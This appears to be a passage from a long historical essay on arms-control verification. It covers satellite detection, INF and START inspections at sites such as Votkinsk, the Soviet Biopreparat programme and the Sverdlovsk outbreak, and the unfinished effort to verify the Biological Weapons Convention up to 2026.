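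Spare missiles were another gap. SALT I limited launchers, so a missile in a warehouse did not count towards any limit, and satellites could not detect it indoors. Limits on the missiles themselves required inspections, which came later with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) and START treaties.

### A flash over the ocean

The United States also used satellites to look for nuclear explosions above ground. Its Vela satellites carried light sensors, and The Space Review calls them in effect the first satellites used for treaty verification. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice. The fireball brightens, the shock wave around it briefly blocks much of its light, and a second, longer flash follows as the shock wave thins.

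On 22 September 1979 an ageing Vela satellite recorded a double flash that suggested an explosion of two or three kilotons. Its light sensors could only narrow the source to an area nearly 5,000 kilometres across, which included parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and southern Africa. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, neither of which admitted a test. No other satellite confirmed the flash, and American aircraft sent to sample the air found no radioactive debris.

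A White House panel under the engineer Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. The satellite's two sensors had given different readings of the second flash's brightness, a discrepancy unlike any in known tests. The panel thought the signal was better explained by sunlight reflected from debris near the satellite, perhaps after a tiny meteoroid had struck it. Critics pointed to the Vela system's record of more than 40 genuine detections, and the US Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sound signals that it considered consistent with a test. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a nuclear test.

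The later evidence makes a test more likely than the panel judged, but no government has publicly settled whether one took place. The satellite detected something within seconds, but its single record was too ambiguous to establish what had happened. Even proof of an explosion would not have identified the country responsible.

### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars as well as interceptors, because the radars needed to guide a nationwide missile defence take years to build, and their construction would reveal a violation early. New radars for detecting missile attack had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but radars for tracking satellites could be anywhere.

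In July 1983 American satellites detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. American analysts replied that it closely resembled known early-warning radars and that its direction suited missile warning far better than space tracking. It would also fill a gap in Soviet warning coverage. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a probable violation in January 1984, and the Soviet government responded by complaining about new American radars in Greenland and Britain.

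Three members of the US Congress visited the unfinished site in September 1987 and doubted that it was built to direct missile defences in war. Their doubts did not answer the legal charge that the Soviet Union had put an early-warning radar in a forbidden place. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. His government had already agreed to dismantle it.

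Satellite monitoring worked at Krasnoyarsk, but slowly. Analysts identified the radar before it could operate, although construction had probably been under way for at least two years on a structure that Shevardnadze compared in size to the pyramids. The Soviet Union took another six years to admit the violation. Better cameras would have done little to shorten that delay, because both sides knew what the building looked like and were arguing about what it was for.

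### Pokhran, 1995 and 1998

The United States also used satellites to try to foresee Indian nuclear tests in time to dissuade India from them. Such tests were lawful because India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the test ban. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations at the Pokhran test site in Rajasthan. The US ambassador showed Indian officials photographic evidence, the story reached the press in December, and India did not test.

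The warning achieved its purpose, but India also learned from it which activities had given the preparations away. When India prepared again in 1998, its teams hid the signs of those activities and made the remaining work look routine. India set off three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. American intelligence had not predicted either round.

India's precautions were only part of the reason. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had come to power in March, had openly promised to consider nuclear weapons, but its leaders had given American officials reassuring signals. A review for the CIA by retired Admiral David Jeremiah found that analysts had assumed the new government would weigh the consequences of testing much as Americans would. It also found that the agencies collected more imagery than their analysts could examine. Press reports said a satellite had photographed signs of an imminent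 test hours before the first explosions, but nobody had studied the pictures in time. KENNEN and its successors had cut delivery time to minutes, so the remaining delay was in examining the images.

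## Inspectors at missile plants and bases, 1986–2001

The two sides needed inspectors on the ground to check what was inside missile canisters, garages and factories, but the Soviet Union had treated inspectors as potential spies for almost thirty years.

### Why Moscow agreed

The Soviet position changed in Stockholm in September 1986, when 35 states agreed on rules for announcing large military exercises in Europe. Under the Stockholm Document, a state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the host had no right to refuse. Four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48. A state could keep inspectors out of restricted areas and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections.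 In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

The Soviet Union accepted inspectors for political reasons, not because of any new instrument. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the country since March 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and needed agreements that Washington would sign. American governments had long blamed Soviet secrecy for the lack of such agreements, so accepting inspectors took away their best argument. The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, which Soviet officials first tried to keep quiet, had also made secrecy harder to defend. It is difficult to say how much each of these reasons mattered.

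Gorbachev also stood to gain the removal of NATO's new missiles. In 1979 NATO had responded to a new Soviet missile, the three-warhead SS-20, by offering talks and planning to deploy missiles of its own from late 1983. The Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) puts the planned force at 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. The Pershings could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 removed them, along with all other American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

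The United States now had to consider Soviet inspectors on its own territory. In March 1987 it had proposed short-notice inspections of any suspected site, but by August, when the Soviets seemed ready to accept, it had withdrawn the proposal. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not want Soviet officers near secret programmes unrelated to these missiles, companies worried about trade secrets, and the allies who hosted American missiles would have had to admit inspectors too. Officials defended the withdrawal by saying that the treaty had meanwhile become a total ban, which is easier to check than a limit. That was a fair point, but it did not address the problem of missiles at undeclared sites. The final treaty confined inspectors to listed sites.

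### Counting and destroying

Each side first declared its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* lists 826 Soviet and 689 American intermediate-range missiles, with shorter-range missiles listed separately. Of the Soviet total, 356 were non-deployed missiles, a category SALT I had not limited.

| Inspection | When | Purpose |
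|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Check the declared numbers at each site |
| Elimination | 1988–1991 | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers |
| Closeout | After a site gave up its missiles | Confirm that nothing banned remained there |
| Short-notice | 1988–2001 | Return to current and former sites: 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
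| Portal monitoring | 1988–2001 | Watch the gates of one plant in each country, day and night |

On a short-notice visit, inspectors flew to an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name the site to inspect. The hosts then had nine hours to take them there, and had to stop missiles from leaving until the team arrived. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours. The treaty's implementing agreement lists more than 80 Soviet bases, depots and plants, so even 20 visits a year could reach only about a quarter of them, but a commander hiding a missile could not know whether inspectors would choose his base next.

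The equipment was mostly tape measures, scales and instant cameras. The two sides negotiated detailed rules for its use in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. A measurement within 3 per cent of the declared figure was acceptable. Inspectors treated a container as big enough to hold a banned missile if it had at least 99 per cent of the missile's dimensions. The host took the photographs and gave the inspectors a copy. If the inspectors forgot their scales, the host did not have to open the container as a substitute for weighing it.

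Crews destroyed the missiles by burning them, blowing them up, cutting them apart or sometimes launching them. Each country first removed the nuclear devices and guidance equipment from its missiles and kept them. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading American inspectors to the Kapustin Yar test range to watch a missile's destruction. He says the Soviets gave them complete access during a preliminary inspection. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles.

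### Twenty centimetres

The hardest technical problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals region about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. According to an official history, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25's.

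Up to 30 American inspectors could live at the factory gate, but they could not enter the factory. They walked its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked the traffic through its only exit, which had one road and one rail line. They could look inside any vehicle or railcar with a cargo space at least 14 metres long. They measured the canister of each missile that came out, and eight times a year they could have the Soviets remove the end cap from a canister the inspectors chose.

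Eight openings a year were only a weak deterrent to a small violation. If, for illustration, the factory shipped 80 canisters in a year and one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 per cent. The Americans therefore wanted to check every missile, and brought in CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure the length and diameter of the second stage through the canister while a cable pulled the railcar past.

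An X-ray machine that can measure a rocket stage can also show how the stage is built. The two governments therefore agreed that parts of the missile would not be X-rayed. The Soviets had the right to install a similar machine in Utah, but the implementing agreement required them to explain first how its design would prevent it from imaging the excluded parts and how it would store data.

CargoScan was not ready for testing until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. The Americans declared it operational in February, but the Soviets objected to its safety procedures and to storing its images on magnetic tape. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the Soviets wanted to be sure it photographed only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow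 Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about how the X-rays might affect the solid fuel.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Soviets refused to let the inspectors scan it. The railcar stood in a building at the gate for eight days under joint guard, while the factory ran up $27,000 in late-delivery fines. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. The railcar then left unscanned, and two more followed. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures. By the end of the month the inspectors were scanning missiles.

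The United States reasonably called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. The Soviets had let the inspectors look directly at the missile, so they were probably protecting its internal design rather than hiding an SS-20. The dispute had reached the highest political level, but its cause was a narrow technical problem that engineers could settle.

The Soviet inspectors had an easier task because the United States was not assembling a permitted missile that looked like a banned one. They were stationed at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The United States chose the plant mainly so that both countries would have inspectors at a gate. Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left. The Soviets could look at and measure any missile stage at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across, so they needed no X-ray machine.

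### One warhead or three

Inspectors also had to tell the two missiles apart at Soviet bases, where SS-25s had moved into former SS-20 sites. CargoScan was at the factory, and the Soviets did not want to keep opening the canisters of armed missiles. But the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, and an SS-20 carried three warheads while an SS-25 carried one. A 1990 article by Ewing and Marlow of Sandia National Laboratories, reproduced by Glaser, describes the detector that used this difference. It held twelve tubes of helium-3 gas in a plastic block and counted neutrons without sorting them by energy, which limited what it could reveal about a warhead's design.

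The Americans picked two SS-20s and two SS-25s from groups of nine to get reference readings for each type of missile. Soviet technicians took detector readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid beneath each canister, and along its top and side, while American inspectors watched. On later visits, inspectors compared a canister's readings with the SS-25 pattern. To guard against hidden functions in the detector, the Soviets bought one of the first three that the Americans delivered, and they could partly dismantle the others.

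### What the inspections missed

Inspectors carried out about 850 INF inspections. Baker finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of INF and the later strategic treaties, but a case from March 1990 shows that inspections could miss missiles of a banned type. Almost two years after the INF treaty took effect, East Germany was found to have 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, which the treaty banned. Moscow replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect and no longer owned them, and that East Germany was not a party. The explanation did not satisfy the US government. If the Soviet account was true, the missiles were outside the treaty's terms but still undercut its purpose. Inspectors had no right to search unlisted sites in East Germany for missiles.

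The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, long before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729.

### START's additions

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in July 1991, applied inspection to the long-range missiles and bombers that mattered most to both. It limited these forces instead of abolishing them, so inspectors had to tell permitted missiles from extra ones. START had twelve types of inspection, compared with five under INF. The extra work required more trained people, and according to a US law in GovInfo's collection, INF was already straining the supply of staff with the right technical and language skills.

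The two sides again exchanged data on numbers and locations, and START required a unique serial number on each mobile intercontinental missile. These tags make cheating riskier, because an inspector who finds one missile without a valid number has found a violation without counting the whole force. Ifft also describes sealing containers with a loop of fibre-optic cable. Crushing the ends together leaves a pattern that is very hard to copy, and a special camera can check whether anyone has opened the loop.

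Some provisions made satellites and other remote sensors more useful. Either side could ask the other to open the roofs of its mobile-missile garages, or drive the launchers halfway out, so that analysts could count them in satellite images. START also required each country to broadcast most of the radio data, or telemetry, from its missile tests without encryption and to hand over recordings afterwards. Analysts could use a missile's acceleration to work out its throw-weight, the weight of the load it carried, which American planners had had no way to check before SALT I.

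Like SALT II, START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, but inspectors could now check that number. Up to ten times a year they could choose a missile, have the host expose its front end, and count the re-entry vehicles, which the host could cover to hide their exact shape. Two former directors of the American inspection agency argue in Defense One's *Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct* that nobody could count deployed warheads without inspectors on site. They had an obvious interest in the agency's work, but satellites could not have done the count instead.

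START inspectors had carried out more than 1,100 inspections by 2009. American monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START, and over 21 years the monitors there checked more than 100,000 road vehicles, about 13 a day, and more than 11,000 railcars.

### Proving that a warhead is real

Neither treaty required anyone to prove that an object was a nuclear warhead. Under START, inspectors used neutron detectors to check that objects the host called non-nuclear were non-nuclear. If the detector found no neutrons above the natural background, the object was very unlikely to contain a plutonium warhead.

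A treaty that counted or dismantled warheads would instead require proof that a container holds a real warhead, which a high neutron reading does not provide. The container might hold a piece of plutonium while the warhead is stored elsewhere. Ifft lists measurements that would help to rule this out. Gamma rays can show whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and how old it is, and the timing of neutrons can indicate its mass and whether it is symmetrical. But the more precisely inspectors measure these things, the more they learn about the weapon's design. If the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, sharing that knowledge with them would also violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

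Researchers have worked on two ways to check whether an object is a warhead. One tests for a few attributes that any warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but a good enough fake might pass. The other compares the object with a "template", a set of readings from a warhead of the same type, so inspectors need some reason to believe that the template came from a real warhead. Highly enriched uranium is harder to check because it emits little radiation. Inspectors may have to fire neutrons at it, which reveals more about the warhead.

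Either method could use an information barrier, a closed box that takes the measurements, stores nothing and shows only a green or a red light. Both sides have to trust the box. If the host builds it, the inspectors may suspect that it can show green on command, but if the inspectors build it, the host may suspect that it has a hidden memory. At Votkinsk, the Soviets had sent out three missiles unscanned because they did not yet trust a machine that measured the length of a rocket stage, which is far less secret than a warhead.

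The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on these problems in the Trilateral Initiative and made some progress before it ended in 2002. The United States and Russia failed to agree on monitoring at Mayak, a storage site in the Urals built with American help for material from dismantled Russian weapons. No treaty between the two countries has limited warheads in storage.

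## Biopreparat and the failed talks on biological inspections, 1972–2026

The superpowers eventually put inspectors at each other's missile plants, but they agreed to ban biological weapons completely without any inspectors. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a month before SALT I. The convention entered into force in March 1975 and forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer germs and toxins for hostile use.

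Britain had proposed a stronger treaty in July 1969, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted its ban on research and its provisions for verification, according to 2013 lecture slides from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and his officials thought the weapons had too little military value for cheating to matter much. Under the final treaty, a state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

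The convention is also hard to check because of how it defines a violation. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the current talks, explains the "general purpose criterion", under which a state may hold a germ or toxin only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule keeps the treaty up to date, since it covers organisms that nobody has discovered yet. But a legal laboratory and an illegal one may differ only in their owners' intentions, which no sensor can detect.

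### The civilian cover

When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, but it had run a weapons programme since 1928 and had recently decided to expand it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1972. The official documents remain secret, so much of the history rests on what former employees have told researchers.

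Scientific ambition was part of the motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading scientists told the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1971 that the new genetic techniques could produce better weapons. CISSM concludes that the scientists mainly wanted money for molecular genetics. The military gained a chance to get ahead of the United States, which had just given up its biological weapons.

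The Soviets may also have doubted that the United States had given up its biological weapons. Until mid-1971, American agencies fed Moscow false information that the United States was keeping a secret offensive programme. CISSM finds no trace of this deception in the available Politburo papers, so it may have had no effect. It was still foolish while negotiating a treaty that neither side could verify. The United States did invite Soviet ministers to see its converted weapons laboratories, but they dismissed the offer.

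A directorate of the General Staff ran the programme's military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and the Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate branch for weapons against crops and livestock. The largest new part was Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that the government set up in the early 1970s to develop medicines and vaccines. It had five main institutes and about 40 other facilities, including some plants that would start making weapons material only if war approached. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat.

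Each institute had cover stories, which its managers called legends. The open legend described civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. A second, secret legend described defence against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a Siberian institute, about 30 of its 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many others probably guessed. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

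The party newspaper *Pravda* reported that the convention had entered into force but did not print the articles containing the ban. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention. Military scientists knew about it, but their superiors assured them that the Americans were cheating too.

### What a satellite could see

American analysts suspected some of these sites early. Press reports in 1975 described satellite pictures of Soviet plants with tall incinerator stacks and large cold-storage bunkers, which a weapons factory would need. A vaccine factory would need them too, to burn infected waste and keep its products cold. Heavy fencing suggested military work, but military work on vaccines was legal.

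Satellites could count missile silos, but the equipment that mattered in a biological plant was indoors, and the Biological Weapons Convention set no limit on how much of it a country could own. Searching for a large stockpile of weapons by satellite would not have worked either, because the Soviet plan relied partly on idle plants that would begin production in a crisis.

Faulty accusations made matters worse. The Soviet Union and its allies had accused the United States of using biological weapons in the Korean War, and Soviet documents published decades later described the charges as fraudulent. In 1981, in what became known as the "yellow rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use in South-East Asia, but CISSM reports that the Soviet programme never produced such toxins. No body existed to investigate such charges, so it was hard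 to establish whether they were true.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The city contained one of the three military institutes. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region.

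Reports from Soviet émigrés reached the West later that year, and the United States raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980. American analysts rechecked earlier satellite pictures and reportedly found roadblocks and decontamination vehicles near the military compound. This deepened their suspicion, but an outbreak caused by bad meat might also have brought out decontamination crews. CISSM counts six or seven American diplomatic protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were damaging the convention and wrecking détente.

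Between 1986 and 1988 Soviet health officials presented the meat story to scientists in Geneva and the United States, with medical details. Some Western experts found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He kept asking to visit the city, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he took a team there in 1992 and 1993.

The team established that the outbreak had come from a leak by working out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, whereas contaminated meat sold around the city should have caused scattered cases. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples and autopsy notes, which showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in.

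Meselson's team documented at least 66 deaths. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, the text of a speech, gives more than 100. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said publicly that military work had caused it.

The evidence that the outbreak came from a leak rather than bad meat consisted of addresses, autopsies and weather records. Most of it existed within weeks, but foreign investigators had no right to collect it. If a treaty had let them examine suspicious outbreaks, the Soviet government would have had to choose in 1979 whether to admit them and risk discovery or refuse and draw more suspicion. Even if investigators had proved a leak, the government could still have argued that it was growing anthrax to test a vaccine, which is allowed, although the quantity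 would have been hard to explain.

### Two defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He was the first senior insider to describe the programme to Western governments, about 17 years after it began to expand. Satellite images had shown buildings, and Pasechnik could explain what happened inside them and which ministry gave the orders.

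The British and American governments protested privately to Moscow in May 1990 and said they did not want a public discussion. They needed Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and other arms treaties, and did not want to weaken him at home. Gorbachev first said he would find out, and later denied that the programme existed.

He knew that it did, because Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, had sent him a three-page memorandum in May 1990 that described the programme, with some falsehoods mixed in. According to CISSM, only four people at the top of the government knew everything. Alibek helped write the official denial and took it to a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who told him that "none of what is written here is true". Western diplomats were therefore negotiating with officials who either did not know the facts or had to lie about them.

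Alibek defected in autumn 1992. He had run one of the largest production plants before becoming Biopreparat's deputy director, so he could describe production as well as research. Yeltsin had already admitted the violation, and Alibek's main contribution was to show its scale. CISSM disputes one widely repeated claim associated with him, that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles ready to carry biological weapons. It notes that the claim was not in his debriefings and that American intelligence did not believe it.

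### Visits without agreed rules

In January 1991, American and British experts made their first visits, to four Biopreparat institutes. Guided by Pasechnik's account, they found equipment and test rooms that their hosts, who denied everything, could not convincingly explain as vaccine research. Soviet experts visited American sites that December.

Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme in April 1992. But he put a commission led by Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons programme, in charge of dismantling it, and he never kept his promise to dismiss the officials who had run the biological one. Russia's declaration under the convention that year, which should have described the past programme, was so incomplete that the United States and Britain demanded talks. In September the three governments signed a statement in Moscow. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union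 had broken the convention, and all three agreed to visits, first at civilian sites and later at military ones.

Western teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and what they saw confirmed their suspicions. Russian teams visited sites in the West, including commercial plants of the drug company Pfizer. But no Western team ever saw the three Russian military institutes.

The visits stopped because the three governments had agreed to access in principle without settling the details. Russian officials insisted on working out "rules of the road", procedures and lists of definitions before anyone entered a military site. They claimed the lack of such rules had caused false accusations after the earlier visits. They also used the promise of equal treatment to demand access to American military medical laboratories abroad. Britain had opposed reciprocity from the start, because it let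 the country under suspicion act as though all three were suspects.

Some of the Russian demands would have been reasonable in another setting. The INF negotiators had settled the rules before any inspector travelled, and one detail left unsettled caused a lot of trouble at Votkinsk. But both governments wanted the Votkinsk inspections to work. In the biological talks, the Russian foreign ministry reached agreements that the defence ministry then reversed. American officials kept raising the issue until 1996, when Yeltsin told President Clinton to stop.

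Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the Soviet programme was offensive. Zilinskas suspects that parts of the old programme survive, but he notes that the military institutes remain closed to outsiders, so nobody outside Russia can inspect them to check.

### Twenty-one measures

In 1991, while the visits were going on, the convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether a permanent inspection system could work. The group examined 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, collecting data on trade in equipment, comparing national declarations and using satellites. Others required access to a site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples or keeping monitors there permanently.

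The experts reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could be useful. Sampling alone, for example, can be inconclusive. A dangerous organism found in a vaccine plant may be there to make the vaccine, and if inspectors find none, the operators may have cleaned the equipment. But a sample can expose a lie if the plant declared that its staff never worked with that organism. Inspectors can then use production records and interviews to check whether the plant's explanation makes sense.

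Other kinds of arms control offered only limited guidance for biological inspections. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and investigate when some is missing, but a missing gram of microbes means little because a facility can grow a large stock from almost nothing. According to a 2024 article from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, some observers doubt whether such material accounting could work for biology. The article adds that some form of routine inspection may be technically possible, but that members would have to decide how much they were willing to pay for it.

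### The protocol and its rejection

In 1995 the members, meeting as the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a legally binding addition to the convention. By spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

| Part of the draft | How it would have worked | Main weakness or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States report defence programmes, vaccine plants, high-containment laboratories and certain other sites | A cheat could leave a site out |
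| Random visits | Small teams spend up to two days at declared sites, with two weeks' notice | The host has time to prepare, and most visits go to honest states |
| Clarification | States question a doubtful declaration, and may ask for a visit if the answer is poor | Slow, and the host keeps much control over access |
| Investigations | Larger teams examine an alleged attack, a suspicious outbreak or a suspected site | The organisation's council could refuse to investigate a site |

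Drug and biotechnology companies worried about losing trade secrets. A company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows best, and a small sample or a look at the control panel might reveal either. Companies also feared that a visit under a weapons treaty would harm their reputation. The American industry association opposed random visits but was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions.

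Britain and several other countries held trial visits at laboratories and vaccine plants. They generally reported that experienced visitors could learn a good deal in a short time while the host protected its secrets through managed access. The results were encouraging about whether inspections would harm an honest company. But because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons programme to hide, the trials were a much weaker test of whether inspectors would catch a government that was hiding one.

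On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the draft protocol. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not help anyone verify compliance and would endanger company secrets and defence research. It proposed no changes that would have made the text acceptable, and at the end of the year it also tried to end the group's mandate.

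The concern about defence research had a real basis. In September 2001 press reports revealed that American agencies had been running secret biological defence projects. For one of them, they built a small test plant in Nevada to learn whether such a site could be detected. Officials said the projects were legal. Under the protocol, the United States might have had to declare some of them and explain why they were defensive, as it had asked the Soviet Union to do.

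Other countries were obstacles too. Russia wanted fixed definitions and threshold quantities, which other states feared would narrow the ban, and several developing countries wanted fewer controls on exports. The group worked by consensus, so the draft might have failed even with American support. But the United States rejected it first, and that ended the talks. CISSM says the rejection destroyed the possibility of verification measures for the convention.

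### Would a partial system have been worth having?

Opponents of biological verification point out that weapons makers and vaccine makers can use the same organisms, equipment and skills. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe this may make true verification impossible. If so, an inspection that found no violation could do harm by giving other governments unjustified confidence that a country was complying. Opponents often cite Iraq, where UN inspectors took years to uncover the biological programme despite having far stronger powers than the protocol offered.

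Supporters of the protocol reply that inspectors can make cheating harder without proving a country innocent. A false declaration has to match the buildings, the records and the staff's accounts, and a mistake at one site can expose the others.

Suppose inspectors make seven random visits a year for ten years to a country whose weapons programme is spread across all its declared sites, as Biopreparat largely was. If each visit has a 5 per cent chance of finding something the hosts cannot explain, the chance of at least one such discovery is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.95⁷⁰). At 1 per cent per visit, it is still about 50 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the visits are independent. If the same cover story works at every site, the chance of discovery is lower. If the programme is confined to a single undeclared laboratory, random visits to declared sites will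 never find it.

By November 1986 the Soviet Politburo was discussing how to get rid of its biological weapons stocks and the machines that filled the bombs. According to CISSM, it did so because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites. The Politburo set a timetable of about 18 months, but the military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions. They destroyed the stocks and removed the machines between 1989 and 1991.

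So the prospect of inspection made the Soviet Union give up weapons that it had kept through a decade of diplomatic protests. But the programme's advanced research continued, and some production continued for several years. Officials were also removing the items that were hardest to explain to visitors, which would have made the remaining work harder to identify.

The Bush administration was probably right that the protocol it rejected could not have shown with confidence that a country was complying, but that was a demanding test. The protocol would have been weak against a small hidden laboratory and fairly strong against a programme with dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees, the only kind a major power had yet been caught running. It was reasonable in 2001 to worry that future programmes would be smaller, but it is harder to see why having no visits at all was a better response.

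### Back in Geneva

For two decades after 2001, the convention's members met regularly but did not negotiate on verification. They relied mainly on confidence-building measures, which are yearly reports on matters such as laboratories and disease outbreaks. The reports vary in quality, and many states do not submit them. MP-IDSA gives the convention's 2023 budget as $2.1 million, enough for its meetings and a support staff of four. By then, the Chemical Weapons Convention had maintained its own inspectorate for a quarter of a century.

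The American position softened a little in 2021. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach* (2021) called for new measures on transparency and compliance and urged delegations to abandon "all-or-nothing mindsets". In December 2022 the members created a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years and, like the Ad Hoc Group, could decide only by consensus.

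On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Few people had expected him to propose verification, which the United States had resisted for 24 years. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel saw a political opportunity and urged other governments to use it quickly, but noted that no expert expected AI to solve the verification problem on its own.

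The announcement came without a plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a specialist's blog post, reports finding no fact sheet or working paper behind it, and no further news until a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer for that event, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of what AI is and how it could help. Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, suggested using AI to prepare the yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" but did not connect it with AI. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided a question about how anyone would show that such a system worked.

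Some of these uses are sensible. Software could compare thousands of publications, purchases and declarations, and pick out sites whose activities seem inconsistent. That would help with the kind of overload that left pictures of Pokhran unexamined in 1998. But Biopreparat's managers wrote their public cover story for outsiders who would compare such records. AI could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but the convention still gives nobody the right to visit them.

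The working group missed its target of finishing in 2025 and added meetings in 2026. In February its members agreed that the convention's next review conference, in 2027, should set up a new group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its task. Some delegations held that only legally binding measures could be effective, while others wanted to consider a mix of binding and non-binding measures. The United States wanted verification to cover the treaty's core prohibitions. Many others wanted it to cover more, in some cases including the promise of help with peaceful biology. The new group would also examine which methods could contribute to verification, a question VEREX had answered in 1993.

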